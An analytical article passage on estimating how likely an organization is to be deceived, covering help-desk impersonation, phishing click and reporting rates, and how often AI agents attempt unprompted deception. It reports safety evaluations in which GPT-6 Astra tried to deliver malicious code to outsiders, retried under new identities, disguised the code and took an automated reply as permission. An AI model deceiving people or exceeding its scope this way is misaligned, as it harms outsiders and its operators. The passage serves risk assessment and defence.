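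Both ends of the range are unlikely, because each combines two extreme values. But an organization that hasn't measured its own rates can't rule out much of that range. The bottom row is more useful for making a decision, because even with both high values, the check keeps exposure at 16%.

### A help desk that takes repeated calls

An attacker who phones a help desk can keep calling until somebody agrees. Suppose, as an invented example, that a help desk has ten workers, who must phone an employee back before resetting their password. Nine workers always do, but the tenth feels sorry for callers in a hurry and grants half of the false requests. Each call reaches a worker at random, so the probability p that a false request succeeds is one-tenth times one-half, or 5%.

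The desk refuses 95% of false requests, which would look respectable in an audit, but the attacker has a 40% chance of succeeding within ten calls and a 79% chance within 30. More training for the nine careful workers wouldn't lower those odds, because the successes all come from the tenth worker, who accepts half of false requests. An auditor who tested each worker once would miss this half the time.

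Now suppose the software blocks every reset until the employee's manager approves it. If a manager wrongly approves one request in 200, and the worker's leniency no longer matters, exposure is 5% after ten calls and 14% after 30.

The rule has to apply to everyone, because an attacker can claim any exception on every call, however few honest callers need it.

The help desk can also reduce n, the number of attempts. If one refusal blocks further resets of that account until the employee comes in person, the attacker gets only one call per employee. The attacker can still impersonate someone else, so the desk also needs a shared record that lets workers notice a run of similar calls about different people.

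The 5% could easily be too low. In the ViKing experiment, AI callers asked 20 people who had heard the strongest warning for a fictional password, and six gave it. At 30% per call, an attacker would have a 97% chance of succeeding within ten calls. The participants were playing secretaries and had nothing to lose, so the rate among real secretaries is probably lower. For a desk without a strict rule, a range of 40% to 97% therefore reflects what is known better than either number alone.

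### When attempts affect each other

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which can be tested with the San Diego data. Employees there received about 7.5 simulated emails each and clicked on 12.7% of them. If every employee had been equally likely to click each time, about 64% would have clicked at least once and about 1% at least four times. Ho and colleagues found that 56% clicked at least once and 3.5% at least four times. Some people click repeatedly, so further emails to the same person add less exposure than the formula predicts.

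When an attacker writes once to each of 20 people chosen at random, shared circumstances matter more than differences between individuals, because the average click rate already reflects those differences. Colleagues have similar habits and training, and they may all receive the same story.

The San Diego emails show how large this effect can be. Their click rates ranged from 1.8% to 30.8%, with an average of about 12.6%. At that average, the formula gives a 93% chance of at least one click among 20 people. But if the attacker picks one of the ten emails at random and sends it to all 20, the chance is 79%, the average of the ten emails' separate chances. The attacker is more likely to get no clicks than the formula implies, but also more likely to get several.

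Employees who report a message can end a campaign early. Imagine that an attacker writes to people one at a time, and that the first report lets the security team stop everything. If each person reports with probability r, and nobody both reports the message and falls for it, the chance that the attacker succeeds before anyone reports is

p / (p + r) × [1 − (1 − p − r)^n].

Lain and colleagues estimated that 8% to 25% of recipients would report a phishing email. With 20 recipients and p at 10%, this much reporting lowers exposure from 88% to between 29% and 55%. If the 95% check is also in place, reporting lowers exposure from about 10% to between 2% and 5%.

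This is close to the best case, because an attacker who sends all 20 emails at once may get a click before the first report arrives. One report is also less useful if every email is worded differently, or if the deceiver disputes it, as Mythos 5 did.

Attackers also learn from refusals, which increases exposure. Suppose the help-desk caller starts with a 5% chance of success and gains one percentage point after each refusal by learning which questions the workers ask. The chance of success within ten calls is then 63%, compared with 40% if the caller learned nothing. The one-point gain is invented, but agents do change their approach. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes tried again under a new identity, or submitted harmless code before the malicious code, according to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*.

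Some of these corrections raise the estimate and others lower it, and no study has measured them all in one organization. The formula is therefore better for comparing defenses than for predicting how likely an organization is to be deceived next year.

### How often agents try without being told to

All the estimates so far assume that somebody has already decided to deceive. For unprompted deception, the chance that a task ends in a successful deception is

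P(agent gets stuck where a person could help) × P(agent then tries to deceive) × P(person yields and no check intervenes).

The last factor resembles p in the earlier examples. The other two depend on the task, the model and how the operator has set it up.

The best evidence on how often stuck agents try to manipulate people comes from AISI's simulations, in which between 0% and 60% of a model's runs included an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Those simulations used hacking tasks without cyber filters, so the rates can't be applied directly to office work.

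A small change in instructions can greatly change the rate. In the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to act against outsiders, it did so in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs. The true rate with that line could be about 3% to 19%.

Exposure may also depend on how the operator replies when the AI asks for permission. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always got an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that as permission. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks, although the researchers didn't test this.

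The zeros in AISI's results need care. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit for the true rate when something has never happened in n trials. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Any rate higher than this would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time.

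Claude Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% for its rate. GPT-5.5 made no attempt in 500 runs, which gives a limit of 0.6%. But Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same 100 scenarios three times with Opus 5.5 and five times with GPT-5.5, and repeated runs of one scenario probably tend to end the same way. If each scenario counts only once, the limit for both models is 3%.

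Even that applies only to situations like the ones tested. The two limits might not hold if Opus 5.5 did not suspect an alignment test, or if GPT-5.5 met no practical obstacles.

Even a low upper limit on the rate can allow many attempts. If the limit is 1%, an organization whose agents get stuck 10,000 times a year could see up to 100 attempts. These would not be independent, because many of the agents probably run on the same model, and replacing that model could change the behavior of all of them at once.

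### Why one refusal says little about people

There is much less evidence on how often people yield to unprompted deception. In AISI's July 2026 incident, only one outcome is clear, which is that the maintainer refused. What happened to the agent's five file transfers is unknown, and the student Sinan Can Demir ran the code only to test it.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, recommends the rule of three only for samples larger than 30. With one trial, 3/n gives an impossible 300%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more flexible formula for such cases. The exact expression above also works, and for one refusal it gives an upper limit of 95%. If people yielded to such requests 95% of the time, a single request would still be refused one time in 20.

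Counting more attempts doesn't help much. Even if all five file transfers had also failed and each had been an independent attempt, the limit would still be 39%. The attempts were not independent, because the agent was pursuing the same developers about the same project.

AISI's 122 runs help to estimate how often agents try to deceive people, but estimating how often they succeed requires a count of the people they approached. In most of the runs, nobody received a deceptive request, so nobody had a chance to yield or refuse. The 122 runs therefore can't be used as n to conclude that people yield at most 2.5% of the time.

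*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked before drawing conclusions from zero cases. AISI reviewed all 122 runs, which Gooding says contained 212,840 messages, so it probably found most of the attempts. But an agent's log doesn't show what a recipient did with a file. In ordinary work, few operators read their agents' logs so closely, so the employee and the operator might both miss a successful deception.

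This evidence leaves an organization's exposure very uncertain, as an example with invented but not absurd figures shows. Suppose an organization gives its agents 10,000 tasks a year, and in 1% of them an agent gets stuck on something a person could help with.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck agent tries to deceive | 0.1% | 10% |
| Person yields | 5% | 50% |
| At least one success in a year | 0.5% | 99% |
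| The same, with a check that stops 95% | 0.03% | 22% |

A range from 0.5% to 99% is too wide to serve as an estimate of the risk. Measuring the attempt rate would help most, because it varies by a factor of 100 between the columns, while the yield rate varies by a factor of ten. Operators could narrow the attempt rate's range by counting how often their agents get stuck and reading what the agents then write to people.

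An organization can measure how often false requests to its help desk succeed by having testers make them, with the tests spread across all the workers. It would need many tests, because 60 refusals in a row would still be compatible with a success rate of 5% per call. At that rate, someone who called ten times would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. It would take about 600 refusals in a row to bring the upper estimate of that chance down to 5%.
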